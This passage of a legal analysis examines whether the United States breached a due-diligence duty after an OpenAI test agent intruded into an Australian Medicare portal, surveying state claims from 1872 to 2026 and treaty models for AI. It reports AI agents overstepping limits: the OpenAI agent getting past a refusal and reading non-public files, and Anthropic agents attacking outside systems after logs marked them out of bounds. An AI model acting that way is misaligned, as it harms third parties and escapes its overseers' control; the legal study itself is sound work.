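States disagree about whether that is enough to violate sovereignty. France has said that any unauthorised entry into its systems by a foreign state may breach its sovereignty. The United States has said that a remote operation against computers in another country does not automatically violate international law. The Tallinn Manual says that such an operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or stops equipment from working, but it reports disagreement about lesser effects. The agent's conduct most resembles spying, which international law does not prohibit in itself. On the American view, Australia's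 claim would probably fail at this stage, before anyone considered how well the United States had supervised OpenAI.

Australia could argue instead that the intrusion was transboundary harm, but such harm must be significant. The Tallinn Manual's version of due diligence has a similar threshold. On the available facts, the harm was not significant. American lawyers would quote Albanese, who called the direct effects minor, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who called them relatively minor.

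The right to life would not help either, since nobody's life was in danger. Under Druzin and colleagues' argument, the United States might have to regulate OpenAI because of much larger risks, but Australia would have no remedy for this incident.

### What the American government knew

There is no public evidence that American officials knew about the agent before or during the intrusion, and OpenAI itself did not know. Australia would therefore have to argue that the United States should have known, a standard the ICJ has not clearly adopted for this duty.

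That argument would rely on the general danger. By June 2026 developers had published many reports of models misbehaving in tests, and a government that supervised them closely might have asked which tests gave an agent access to the open internet. The United States had also given up one source of information in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, though Druzin and colleagues thought it fell well short of what the risk required. Australia could not prove much with the revocation, because the reports might not have described a test of how well an agent researched medical spending.

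Australia would have a better argument about the delay in warning it. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August but did not write to Australia until 10 September. If American officials learned of it during those four weeks and told nobody, their position would resemble that of the Albanian authorities who saw ships approaching a minefield, though with much less at stake. Nothing on the public record suggests that they knew.

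### What it could have done

The American government issued the export-control directive against Anthropic in June 2026, the same month as the intrusion, without needing a new statute or a long court case. It could therefore hardly argue that it lacked practical power over a frontier developer.

The directive is of limited use to Australia, however, because it only restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI was running the Medicare agent itself in an internal test, which an order to cut off foreign customers would not have stopped. To prevent the intrusion, the government would have needed to set conditions for such tests in advance, because no official could have intervened during a few hours of unnoticed activity.

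It is doubtful whether existing export-control law gives American officials that power. Congress could grant it, and since the Alabama award a state cannot excuse a lack of care by pointing to its own inadequate laws. Australia would still have to show that a reasonably careful government would have obtained the power by June 2026.

### How much care was due

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that OpenAI could easily have prevented the intrusion by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have worked, but it would also have made it impossible to test online research. OpenAI could instead have limited the agent to reading public pages, or had someone watch for attempts to get past a refusal. It discovered the intrusion only by searching old records, which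 suggests that nobody was watching closely enough.

A careful government might therefore have required developers to isolate or monitor agents that lack the usual safeguards, and to warn victims promptly. Warning victims is the cheapest of these measures, and it matters more as attackers exploit weaknesses faster. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between discovering a software weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI knew of the weakness in the Medicare portal for four weeks before it told Australia, and criminals could have found it in that time.

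The American government could answer that other governments did not require these measures either. National rules are useful evidence on this point because they show what regulators thought reasonable in June 2026.

| Rules | Main duties for frontier developers | Did they cover the June test? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No general safety duties | No |
| California | Publish a safety plan and report critical safety incidents | Partly, but the intrusion was probably not reportable |
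| European Union | Assess risks, protect models and report serious incidents | Probably not, if the model was unreleased |
| China | Security assessments and registration for many public services | No, if the model was unreleased |

California's law of 2025 comes closest. It requires the largest developers to consider catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. But its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or the realisation of a catastrophic risk, so an agent reading file names on a foreign server probably wouldn't count. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. Under international law, both California's regulation and federal opposition to it count as conduct of the United States. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

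The EU AI Act goes further for models that Europeans can use. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Druzin and colleagues say that the Act does not directly confront the risk of extinction, although its preamble mentions unintended problems in controlling a model. The Act also generally does not apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. This gap matters more here because OpenAI's agent was doing an internal test.

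China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap. They cover services for the public in China and exclude technology that a company develops but does not offer to that public. Their main purpose is to protect people in China and control what they read. European rules likewise protect the European market. Neither the EU nor China had a rule aimed at what a local developer's unreleased model might do to people in other countries.

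If the standard is the care that governments ordinarily take, as Cockburn argued in 1872, the United States was not far below it in June 2026. Federal law required less than EU law, but EU law probably would not have prevented this intrusion either. Australia would have a stronger case under the Geneva majority's formula, which requires care in proportion to the risk. It would still find it difficult to show that the risk of an agent reading statistics called for a licensing system, but it could more easily argue that the risk called for a duty to tell the victim.

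### A repeat after July

If an OpenAI agent broke into another Australian government website during another internal test in December 2026, the American government could no longer say it had no reason to expect this. After the July attack, it knew which company was involved, which activity was dangerous and what kind of harm could follow.

Later disclosures added to the warning. OpenAI told dozens of organisations about unwanted activity by its models. Its agents had entered websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. Anthropic found that its agents had attacked outside systems, and the Lowy Institute notes that the attacks continued for hours after the company's logs showed the target was out of bounds. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that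 on 27 October the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, listed the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing among new threats.

This would be enough to trigger even the narrower duty, which requires a state to investigate only once it has some reason for suspicion. The warnings would be less specific than those about the Alabama, since nobody would have named the next target. But the American government would know which few companies to ask and what to ask them about.

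The United States could reply that OpenAI had already responded. In September the company published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour. But in Pulp Mills the ICJ expected a government to monitor private operators and enforce its rules. So American officials would need to show that they had checked whether OpenAI's new controls worked, and that somebody would inform foreign victims quickly.

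The intrusions into American government websites could help a claimant, because they prove that American officials had learned of the danger from their own experience. But the United States could also cite them to show that it had left its own agencies just as exposed, and Max Huber thought in 1925 that a state need only protect foreigners' interests as carefully as its own. That defence would fail under the climate opinions, which treat diligence as an objective standard.

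The July disclosures came too late to prevent the original intrusion in June, but they still left time for a warning. If American officials had told OpenAI in July to search its records and contact foreign victims as it found them, Australia might have heard about the portal in mid-August.

A repeat would therefore give Australia a much stronger case on knowledge and care. But if the agent again read only statistics, the United States could again deny any infringement of Australia's rights or any significant harm, and it would still reject the general duty. If the agent instead shut down a hospital's computers, Australia could prove significant harm, and the earlier warnings would make the American failure hard to excuse.

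### Australia's response

Australia complained to OpenAI, not to the American government. On the day of the announcement, Prime Minister Albanese expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) describes unauthorised access to public and non-public files and a forensic investigation, but contains no allegation that international law was breached. On 29 September, OpenAI apologised for the intrusion and for its slow response.

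The government also ordered a rapid review of its own arrangements. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it did not release the report. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a website that tracks AI incidents, the government was considering six obligations for AI companies:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
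- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

The first of these obligations would fill the gap in the European and Chinese rules because it applies before a company releases a model. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce the obligations with financial penalties, and that they would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia. The government planned to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, developers decide whether to report such an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a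 government website*.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also asked officials to consider a new crime. A company whose AI model does harm would commit it if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". National law would then apply a due diligence standard to companies. The new crime would also avoid a difficulty in existing criminal law, which Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, explained after the intrusion. An AI agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor must prove the company's own, which is very hard if the company did not foresee what the agent would do. The Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation into OpenAI, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

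By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Australia had made any claim against the United States. Australia is among the states that accept due diligence as binding in cyberspace, but its government did not publicly accuse the American government of failing in a duty. It may have raised the matter privately. It did join more than 20 other countries in calling for global AI standards and human control.

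The alliance probably explains part of this restraint. Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and its refusal to exempt AI developers from copyright law had already strained relations. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that the intrusion had brought further scrutiny of technology relations between the two countries. A legal claim would have added to the tension for little benefit. The intrusion had ended, and the Trail tribunal had refused to compensate the United States for investigating the smelter's fumes, so Australia could not count on recovering the cost of its own inquiry. At most, it could have hoped for an acknowledgement of the breach and an assurance that the United States would supervise such tests in future.

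## How often states claim and win, 1872 to 2026

Australia's decision not to accuse the United States over the Medicare intrusion was typical. States rarely go to court over another government's failure to control private people or companies, and they collect compensation even less often. If governments do not expect to pay for the harm a careless developer causes, the duty of due diligence may have little effect on how they regulate.

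Nobody seems to have published a count of claims that a state failed to control others. The nearest figure covers compensation of every kind. Paparinskis (2024) notes in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, a proposal for the study he now leads at the ILC, that the ICJ awarded compensation only once in the twentieth century, in Corfu Channel. In later cases that century, the claimants did not ask for a sum, gave too little evidence or dropped the case. The Court has dealt with compensation in three more cases since 2001. One was about Congo's treatment of a Guinean businessman and another was about Nicaragua's own activities in Costa Rica. Only the third, Congo's case against Uganda, involved a failure to control others.

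### The main claims

The table below lists well-known claims that one state brought against another before judges or arbitrators, mainly or partly because the other state had failed to restrain, investigate or warn of someone else's conduct. It omits cases in which responsibility is still undecided. Two murder cases, Janes and Neer, represent the more than three thousand claims that the United States and Mexico filed against each other in the 1920s. The table includes Butterfield for contrast, because the complaint there was that a government had restrained private people too much.

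| Decided | Claimant and respondent | Harm | Finding | Remedy | Time from harm to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1872 | US v. Britain (Alabama) | Raids by ships built in Britain | Failure over three cruisers | $15.5 million | 11 years |
| 1890 | US v. Denmark (Butterfield) | Restraints on two ships | No breach | None | None paid |
| 1926 | US v. Mexico (Neer) | Murder | No breach | None | None paid |
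| 1926 | US v. Mexico (Janes) | Murder | Failure to pursue the killer | $12,000 | At least 23 years, through a general settlement in 1941 |
| 1938 and 1941 | US v. Canada (Trail Smelter) | Fumes | Canada responsible, partly by prior agreement | $350,000 agreed, $78,000 awarded, operating rules | About 9 years from the first formal complaint |
| 1949 | Britain v. Albania (Corfu Channel) | Mines | Failure to warn | £843,947, settled for $2 million | 50 years |
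| 1980 | US v. Iran (Tehran hostages) | Seizure of an embassy | Failure to protect, then Iran's own act | Release ordered, no sum set | None paid under the judgment |
| 2005 | Uganda v. Congo (counter-claim) | Rebel attacks from Congo | No breach over the rebels | None | None paid |
| 2005 and 2022 | Congo v. Uganda | War and plunder | Uganda's own acts, and lack of vigilance in Ituri | $325 million | 24 years to the first instalment |
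| 2007 | Bosnia v. Serbia | Genocide at Srebrenica | Failure to prevent | Declaration | None paid |
| 2010 | Argentina v. Uruguay (Pulp Mills) | Feared river pollution | Failure to notify, but adequate supervision | Declaration | None paid |
| 2016 | Philippines v. China | Fishing and reef damage | Toleration of private fishing | Declaration | None paid |
| 2024 | Ukraine v. Russia | Alleged funding of armed groups | Failure to investigate the alleged funders | Declaration | None paid |
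| 2026 | The Gambia v. Myanmar | Genocide | Myanmar's own acts, and failure to prevent others' | Reparation, amount not yet set | None paid yet |

Without Butterfield, the table has thirteen claims. In ten of them the respondent was responsible for something it had failed to prevent, punish or investigate. Five led to payment, and three of those payments took more than twenty years to arrive.

The success rate of ten out of thirteen overstates the prospects of litigation. Governments usually sue when they have good evidence and a court that can hear them, and claims that foreign ministries quietly drop produce no judgment to count. Lawyers also remember successful claims better than failed ones. The table therefore gives no estimate of how likely an injured state is to sue.

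The Butterfield claim arose in 1854 and 1855, when two American ships carrying munitions put into St Thomas, then a Danish island in the Caribbean, for repairs. The Danish authorities suspected that the ships were being fitted out to attack a friendly country. They demanded a bond and would not let the cargo back on board without proof of its destination. Later the island's fort fired on one of the ships as it left at night without completing the usual formalities. The arbitrator, Sir Edmund Monson, considered whether the authorities had legitimate grounds for suspicion, whether their measures were reasonable and whether the measures lasted longer than necessary (*Sir Edmund Monson to Mr. Blaine*). Denmark won on every point and owed nothing. A government that restrains a dangerous private venture may therefore face a claim, but it has a good defence if it acts on real suspicion and does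 not overreach.

### Congo v. Uganda

Congo's case against Uganda produced the only large modern award that rests even partly on a failure to control others. Ugandan troops fought in eastern Congo from 1998 to 2003 and occupied Ituri district. Congo sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in June 1999. The Court could hear the case because both countries had made general declarations accepting its jurisdiction, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005).

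In 2005 the ICJ held Uganda responsible for killings and looting by its own soldiers, and for its lack of vigilance over others in Ituri. The duty of vigilance there covered plunder by private persons, but senior Ugandan officers had helped commercial firms trade in Congolese resources, including diamonds. Outside Ituri, Uganda did not control the rebels, and the ICJ found no breach of the duty of vigilance over their illegal exploitation of resources. The duty was therefore strongest where Uganda had taken over the powers of a government.

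Uganda made a similar counterclaim, that Congo (then Zaire) had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels on its side of the border. The majority rejected it, largely because the region was remote and the Zairean government had hardly any presence there. *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans* objected that there was no evidence that Zaire had tried to control the rebels. Under the majority's approach, a weak government can do nothing and still avoid responsibility. A government with a frontier AI developer in its capital could hardly argue that the developer was beyond its reach.

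Congo and Uganda failed to agree on reparation, and Congo returned to the Court in 2015. By the final hearings it was claiming more than $11 billion. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the ICJ awarded $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources, less than 3 per cent of the claim in total. The Court could not establish how many civilians had died because of Uganda's breaches, but thought the evidence pointed to between 10,000 and 15,000. It did not separate the harm Uganda had done from the harm it had failed to prevent, so the share of the award attributable to Uganda's lack of vigilance is unknown.

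Uganda called the judgment "unfair and wrong", according to TRT World's *Uganda calls ICJ ruling awarding DR Congo reparations 'unfair and wrong'*. It still made the first of five annual payments of $65 million in September 2022, according to Africanews' *Uganda pays DRC 65m in first installment of war reparations* (2022). allAfrica's *Une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée* (2026) reported that Congo had received $260 million by September 2026, according to its justice ministry. The ministry was then starting a $120 million programme of collective reparations.

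Little of the money seems to have reached the victims. *The scandal of victims' funds in DRC* (2026), from the news site Justice Info, describes accusations of massive embezzlement at the fund that holds Uganda's payments. KT Press' *Congo's $260 Million Uganda Reparations Vanish Into Corruption* (2026) reports that beneficiaries have received only tens of millions. KT Press is based in Rwanda, which has its own conflict with Congo, but it also reports that a former Congolese justice minister was convicted over the embezzlement of nearly $20 million. Uganda's payment is what matters for deterrence, but the award has so far done much less for the people of Ituri.

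### Large harms without a claim

Some of the worst cross-border disasters of the past forty years led to no claim between states. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, fallout contaminated farmland across Europe, and Britain restricted the sale of some sheep until 2012. Several governments reserved the right to claim against the Soviet Union, but none brought a claim. The reactor belonged to the Soviet state, so a claimant would not even have had to prove that the state had failed to supervise a private company.

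Fires on Indonesian plantations and farmland have repeatedly covered Singapore and Malaysia in smoke. Indonesia's president apologised to both countries in 2013, and the World Bank estimated that the 2015 fires cost Indonesia alone about $16 billion. The facts resemble Trail Smelter on a far larger scale, but neither Singapore nor Malaysia took Indonesia to court.

Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' computers and demand payment, are the closest comparison to AI agents. In April 2022 a largely Russian gang called Conti attacked Costa Rica's government so severely that the president declared a national emergency. Costa Rica brought no claim against Russia, although it has sued Nicaragua at the ICJ several times and, in its 2023 statement on cyber law, took one of the broadest views of a state's duty to prevent harm.

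These examples are not a random sample either, but they include more serious damage than most of the cases in the table. The amount of harm a state has suffered is evidently a poor guide to whether it will sue.

### Why injured states hold back

**Consent.** In 1999 Congo sued Uganda, Burundi and Rwanda over the same war. It dropped the case against Burundi, and the judges held that they had no jurisdiction over Rwanda. Fewer than eighty of the UN's 193 members have made a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, as Uganda has, and many of those declarations contain exceptions.

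The United States has tended to leave arrangements under which other countries have sued it. It ended its general declaration in 1985, after the Court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about the contras. In 2005 it withdrew from a protocol that had let Mexico sue it over Mexican prisoners' access to their consuls, and in 2018 it announced its withdrawal from a similar protocol on diplomatic relations. A country harmed by an American AI model would have to fit its complaint within one of the remaining treaty clauses.

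States have sometimes not sued even where a court might have had jurisdiction. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some lawyers argued that the constitution of the World Health Organization gave the ICJ jurisdiction over complaints that China had been slow to share information. The argument was uncertain, and no state brought a case on that basis.

The state being sued usually holds the best evidence. In Congo's case against Uganda, the judges eased this problem for claims about Ituri, but Congo generally had to prove its claims about other areas. Some of the evidence came from a commission of inquiry that Uganda had set up in 2001, whereas Albania had held no inquiry into the Corfu Channel mines.

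Claimants also lose when they could have produced records and did not. Congo recovered nothing for damage to its national electricity company, because the judges expected a government with such close ties to the company to supply the details. In an AI case, the crucial records would be the developer's logs. The injured state could preserve logs from its own hospital or ministry, but it would depend on the developer or the developer's home government for the rest.

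The judges rejected half of Congo's final claim, about $5.7 billion for damage to its whole economy, because Congo had not proved the necessary causal link. Older awards, such as those for the Alabama's victims and the farmers near Trail, also left out indirect losses. Losses from a disruptive AI model could be just as widely spread, through cancelled orders, higher insurance costs and lost confidence.

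**Alliances.** Nicaragua won its case over the contras in 1986 and prepared a detailed claim for compensation. In 1991 a new government, which wanted American aid and better relations with Washington, dropped the claim. Many of the countries that could most easily document harm from an American AI model are American allies, and many of the others depend on American technology.

Another state can sometimes complain instead, as The Gambia did on behalf of the Rohingya. But it is an open question whether an uninjured state can seek compensation on behalf of an injured one, according to *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026).

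Precedent can deter a state from claiming, because any rule it establishes against a neighbour will bind it too. Britain, France, West Germany and Sweden all ran nuclear reactors in 1986, which gave them a reason not to argue for generous compensation after Chernobyl. Britain and France might hesitate over AI for the same reason, since both have their own developers. This concern is weakest for countries with no important developers, though they often have the least money for a long case.

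### Settlements, countermeasures and investors

A list of judgments leaves out the disputes that governments settle privately. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Chinese crowds damaged American diplomatic buildings. That December, China agreed to pay the United States $2.87 million, and the United States agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy. The two countries with the most important AI developers have already settled a dispute over one government's failure to control private people, and they did so within seven months and without going to court.

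Filing a case can also lead to a settlement. Ecuador sued Colombia in 2008 over herbicide that drifted across the border when Colombia sprayed coca fields. In 2013 Colombia agreed to pay $15 million and keep the spraying away from the border. Colombia's government ran the spraying itself, so Ecuador had less to prove than a state harmed by a private company would.

An injured state can also take countermeasures without a court's permission. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London and flying them on to Paris. The United States threatened to halt some Air France flights, and within about two months the governments had agreed to arbitrate. The arbitrators later held that the American threat was lawful and proportionate.

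Under the ILC's articles, countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state normally has to demand compliance first. It also acts at its own risk, because the countermeasure is itself unlawful if the other state breached no obligation. Countermeasures over AI are therefore dangerous while governments disagree about whether the duty exists. They are also of limited use to a small country. Kenya could suspend a trade concession to the United States, but it would probably suffer more than the American government.

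Private investors have done better than states in claims based on a similar duty. Investment treaties commonly promise foreign investors "full protection and security", and many let an investor start arbitration without its government's help. The first award under such a treaty was AAPL v. Sri Lanka in 1990. AAPL, a Hong Kong company, owned part of a shrimp farm in Sri Lanka. The farm was destroyed and more than twenty people died in January 1987 during an operation by Sri Lankan forces against Tamil rebels.

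The arbitrators could not establish which side had destroyed the farm. They rejected AAPL's argument that the treaty made Sri Lanka strictly liable, but found that the government had not taken reasonable care. It could have tried to remove suspected rebels from the farm's staff peacefully before sending in troops. AAPL had claimed about $8 million, and the arbitrators awarded it $460,000 plus interest three and a half years after the attack. In 1997 other arbitrators ordered Zaire to pay an American company, AMT, $9 million for failing to protect its property from looting soldiers.

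Investors have since brought well over a thousand treaty cases of all kinds, which suggests that a duty of care is much more useful when victims already have a forum for their claims. But the Kenyan hospital has no investment in the United States, so it could not use this route. Investment treaties may even discourage regulation, since a foreign shareholder in an AI company could challenge a strict new rule. Oyarzábal warns that large awards can deter states from legitimate public measures, and cites a case against Costa Rica in which interest raised a $4.15 million valuation to an award of about $16 million. He also supports Paparinskis's proposal for a safeguard against crippling compensation.

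### An invented calculation

The expected cost of failing to regulate can be written as the chance of a claim, times the chance that it wins money, times the award. All three numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an AI agent from an unsupervised developer does $1 billion of damage abroad. Suppose also that the injured state has a 5 per cent chance of bringing a claim, and that the claim has a 20 per cent chance of winning $300 million, close to what Uganda owed. The expected cost to the developer's home state is 0.05 × 0.20 × $300 million, or $3 million. If the state paid only after 23 years, the present cost would be just under $1 million at a 5 per cent discount rate.

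In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. At that rate they would spend $3 million in about thirteen minutes. This is private investment, not government revenue, so the comparison shows only scale. But a government that expects tax revenue and military advantages from AI will not slow the industry to save $3 million.

The result changes if the disaster is large enough. If the damage is $100 billion, with a 50 per cent chance of a claim, a 50 per cent chance that the claim succeeds and full compensation, the expected cost is $25 billion. After the same discount it is about $8 billion, which a finance ministry would notice. Before the disaster, however, the ministry would also multiply by the chance that weak supervision leads to it. If that chance is one in a hundred, the expected cost falls to about $80 million.

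Full compensation on that scale is also unlikely. No award in the table comes near it, and the Alabama award is worth perhaps $400 million in today's prices. Iraq paid $52.4 billion for its invasion of Kuwait, but that was for its own aggression, and the Security Council took the money from Iraq's oil revenue. The United States and China could each veto a similar arrangement.

### Whether deterrence needs awards

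Research on crime has generally found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. States differ from individual offenders, but the same reasoning suggests that a small chance of paying decades later is a weak deterrent, even if the sum is large. If the duty of due diligence influences governments, it probably does so in other ways.

A state may supervise its private actors because it fears the same treatment from others. Britain rewrote its Foreign Enlistment Act in 1870, two years before it lost the Alabama arbitration. It had the world's largest merchant fleet, and in a future war a neutral United States could have built raiders for Britain's enemies. The United States and China are in a similar position with AI, because each has valuable networks that the other's models could damage. A government that denies any duty to supervise its own developers will find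 it harder to complain when a foreign AI agent breaks into its hospitals' networks. This fear can influence a state even when no tribunal has jurisdiction, but it is weak when the other country has no developers of its own.

Governments also change their laws after accidents that never reach a court. Switzerland issued new rules on major industrial accidents in 1991, after the Sandoz fire polluted the Rhine. Within five months of Chernobyl, states negotiated a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. It is hard to tell how much of this came from legal duty and how much from public alarm. The Indonesian fires are evidence against relying on either, since the smoke has returned several times despite complaints, an apology and a regional treaty.

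Injured states can also regulate the foreign company themselves. In 2014 Singapore passed a law that lets it penalise companies for fires abroad that cause haze in Singapore. Australia's planned AI rules would apply to foreign developers that want to operate there. A regulator can impose a fine within a year or two, without proving anything against the company's home state. The threat of a fine gives OpenAI a more immediate reason to control its tests than any claim against the United States would, as long as the company wants to keep the Australian market. Kenya or Peru could pass the same law, but a developer might stop serving them.

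## Writing the duty into an agreement on AI

Kenya could achieve little by threatening to close its market to an AI developer, but it could join a treaty in which developers' home states promise to control the developers. The treaty could settle points that customary law leaves in doubt, such as whether the duty of care covers software. The companies would still answer only to national law, as the company that ran the smelter at Trail did.

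Existing agreements offer four models for such a promise.

| Design | Who has duties | What counts as a breach | Who pays for damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare duty of care | States | Failing to take reasonable care | The careless state, for harm that its failure caused |
| Duty to pass and enforce specified laws | States | Lacking the law or, if the text requires it, not enforcing it | Nobody, unless the treaty adds a rule on compensation |
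| Sponsorship | States, and companies through a contract with an international authority | Poor supervision by the state, or breach of contract by the company | The company, and the state for harm that its own failure caused |
| Direct state responsibility | States | Company conduct that violates the treaty | The state, in some cases without any breach |

A bare duty of care could be a single sentence committing each state to take appropriate measures to prevent serious harm abroad from its companies' AI models. This would be the easiest text for governments to sign. If the United States joined, it could no longer deny that it had a duty. But another state, such as Kenya, would still have to argue about which measures were appropriate, usually only after the harm had happened.

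The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains an example of a duty to legislate. Article IV requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development or possession of biological weapons in its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Governments usually do this through criminal law. The convention created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining. Talks on adding inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

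In resolution 1540 of 2004, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to adopt and enforce effective laws against private people who try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council used its power to bind all UN members, so no state had to sign a treaty for the order to apply. A committee collects governments' reports on their laws but cannot punish governments that have no such laws.

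A duty to legislate is useful because a missing statute is easy to prove, and a state can be in breach before any disaster happens. The duty is harder to write for AI than for biological weapons, which governments can simply ban private people from having because they have no lawful private use. AI development is a lawful industry that governments want to keep, so a treaty would have to describe how they should regulate it. The United States and China could each veto an AI version of Security Council resolution 1540, but if the Council adopted one with their support, it would bind every other country with an AI developer at once.

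Sponsorship comes from the law of the sea. A company that wants to mine the international seabed signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and accepts its rules as enforceable. The Authority can fine the company for violations and, in serious cases, suspend or end the contract. The sponsoring state must also supervise the company, as the judges explained in their 2011 opinion.

A seabed miner needs permission from the International Seabed Authority because no state owns the minerals, but an AI developer can train a model in its own country without asking any international body. An AI authority would therefore need something to withhold. For example, member states could agree that only developers with a contract from the authority may sell in their markets or rent their data centres.

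### Space law and the Cosmos 954 settlement

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow private companies as well. They compromised by allowing companies but making governments responsible for them. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (reprinted in United Nations, 2002), a state is responsible for its national activities in space even if a private company conducts them, and it must authorise and continuously supervise the company.

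The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state "absolutely liable" to pay compensation for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If a private American rocket fell on a Kenyan farm, Kenya would not have to show that American officials had been careless. The United States could reduce its liability only by proving gross negligence or intent on the Kenyan side. If the rocket hit another country's satellite in orbit, the United States would pay only if it or people for whom it was responsible were at fault.

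Governments can pass this cost on to companies. American law requires private launch companies to insure against third-party claims, up to $500 million. The companies have no duty to foreign victims under the convention, but it affects them through their licences and insurance premiums.

The best-known claim under the convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, reproduces Canada's statement of claim in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). In it, Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning. Later on the day of the breakup, the Soviet ambassador said that any surviving parts might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands and should not be much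 of a hazard. Canadian teams found that all but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally so.

Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up but claimed only about C$6 million. *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada left out the staff and equipment costs it would have had anyway, and did not ask for interest. On 2 April 1981, after three rounds of talks, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent, without expressly accepting liability.

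The two governments settled in just over three years, faster than most of the claims that courts and arbitrators have decided. Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs. But Cosmos 954 belonged to the Soviet state, so the settlement does not show how readily a government would pay for a private company's accident. It also left open whether clean-up costs count as damage, although Canada had argued that contaminated land was damaged property. An AI treaty would need a clear rule on this, since an intrusion like the one in Australia may cost more to investigate than to repair.

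In the Kenyan hospital example, a rule of absolute liability would avoid the argument over how carefully each government had supervised the AI agent. Under the Liability Convention, states that launch an object together are each liable for the whole loss, and whichever one pays can seek contributions from the others. A similar AI rule would let Kenya claim the whole loss from the United States, which could then seek contributions from Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The treaty's drafters would first have to decide which states to treat like launching states. The Liability Convention defines a launching state as one that launches an object or arranges its launch, or one whose territory or facility is used for the launch.

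Absolute liability under the convention has limits that would matter for AI. The convention covers death, injury to health and loss of property, so it would not obviously cover stolen secrets or false accusations generated by a chatbot. It also excludes harm to the launching state's own nationals. If the two governments cannot settle within a year, either can request a three-member commission, but the commission's award is binding only if both have agreed to that. A government that expects to lose can therefore withhold its agreement, which leaves the award as a recommendation.

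The main obstacle is political. In 1967 hardly any private companies operated in space, so governments gave up little by making the promise. Launches are also few enough for governments to register each object, as a separate convention requires. AI models answer an enormous number of questions every day, and governments are unlikely to accept absolute liability for every wrong answer, though they might accept it for deaths and very large losses. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) calls the space convention an interesting model but notes that international law mostly requires only due diligence.

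### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the only binding international treaty devoted to AI, is much weaker on private companies than the space treaties. Under Article 3, the parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", but it can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen.

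Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The European Union will apply the obligations through its AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. The act mostly excludes testing before release, so the Union's declaration would probably do little to help Australia if a French developer's unreleased agent broke into an Australian server during a test.

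The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the negotiations, and some of them might have rejected a stricter rule. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also relates the treaty's scope to the setting in which states negotiated it.

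The treaty's drafters also deliberately wrote its principles at a high level of generality, according to an official explanatory report that Druzin and colleagues quote. The treaty excludes AI activities related to national security (European Commission, 2025). If two parties disagree about whether one of them has done enough, they must negotiate or find another peaceful method, and the treaty does not give a court the power to decide.

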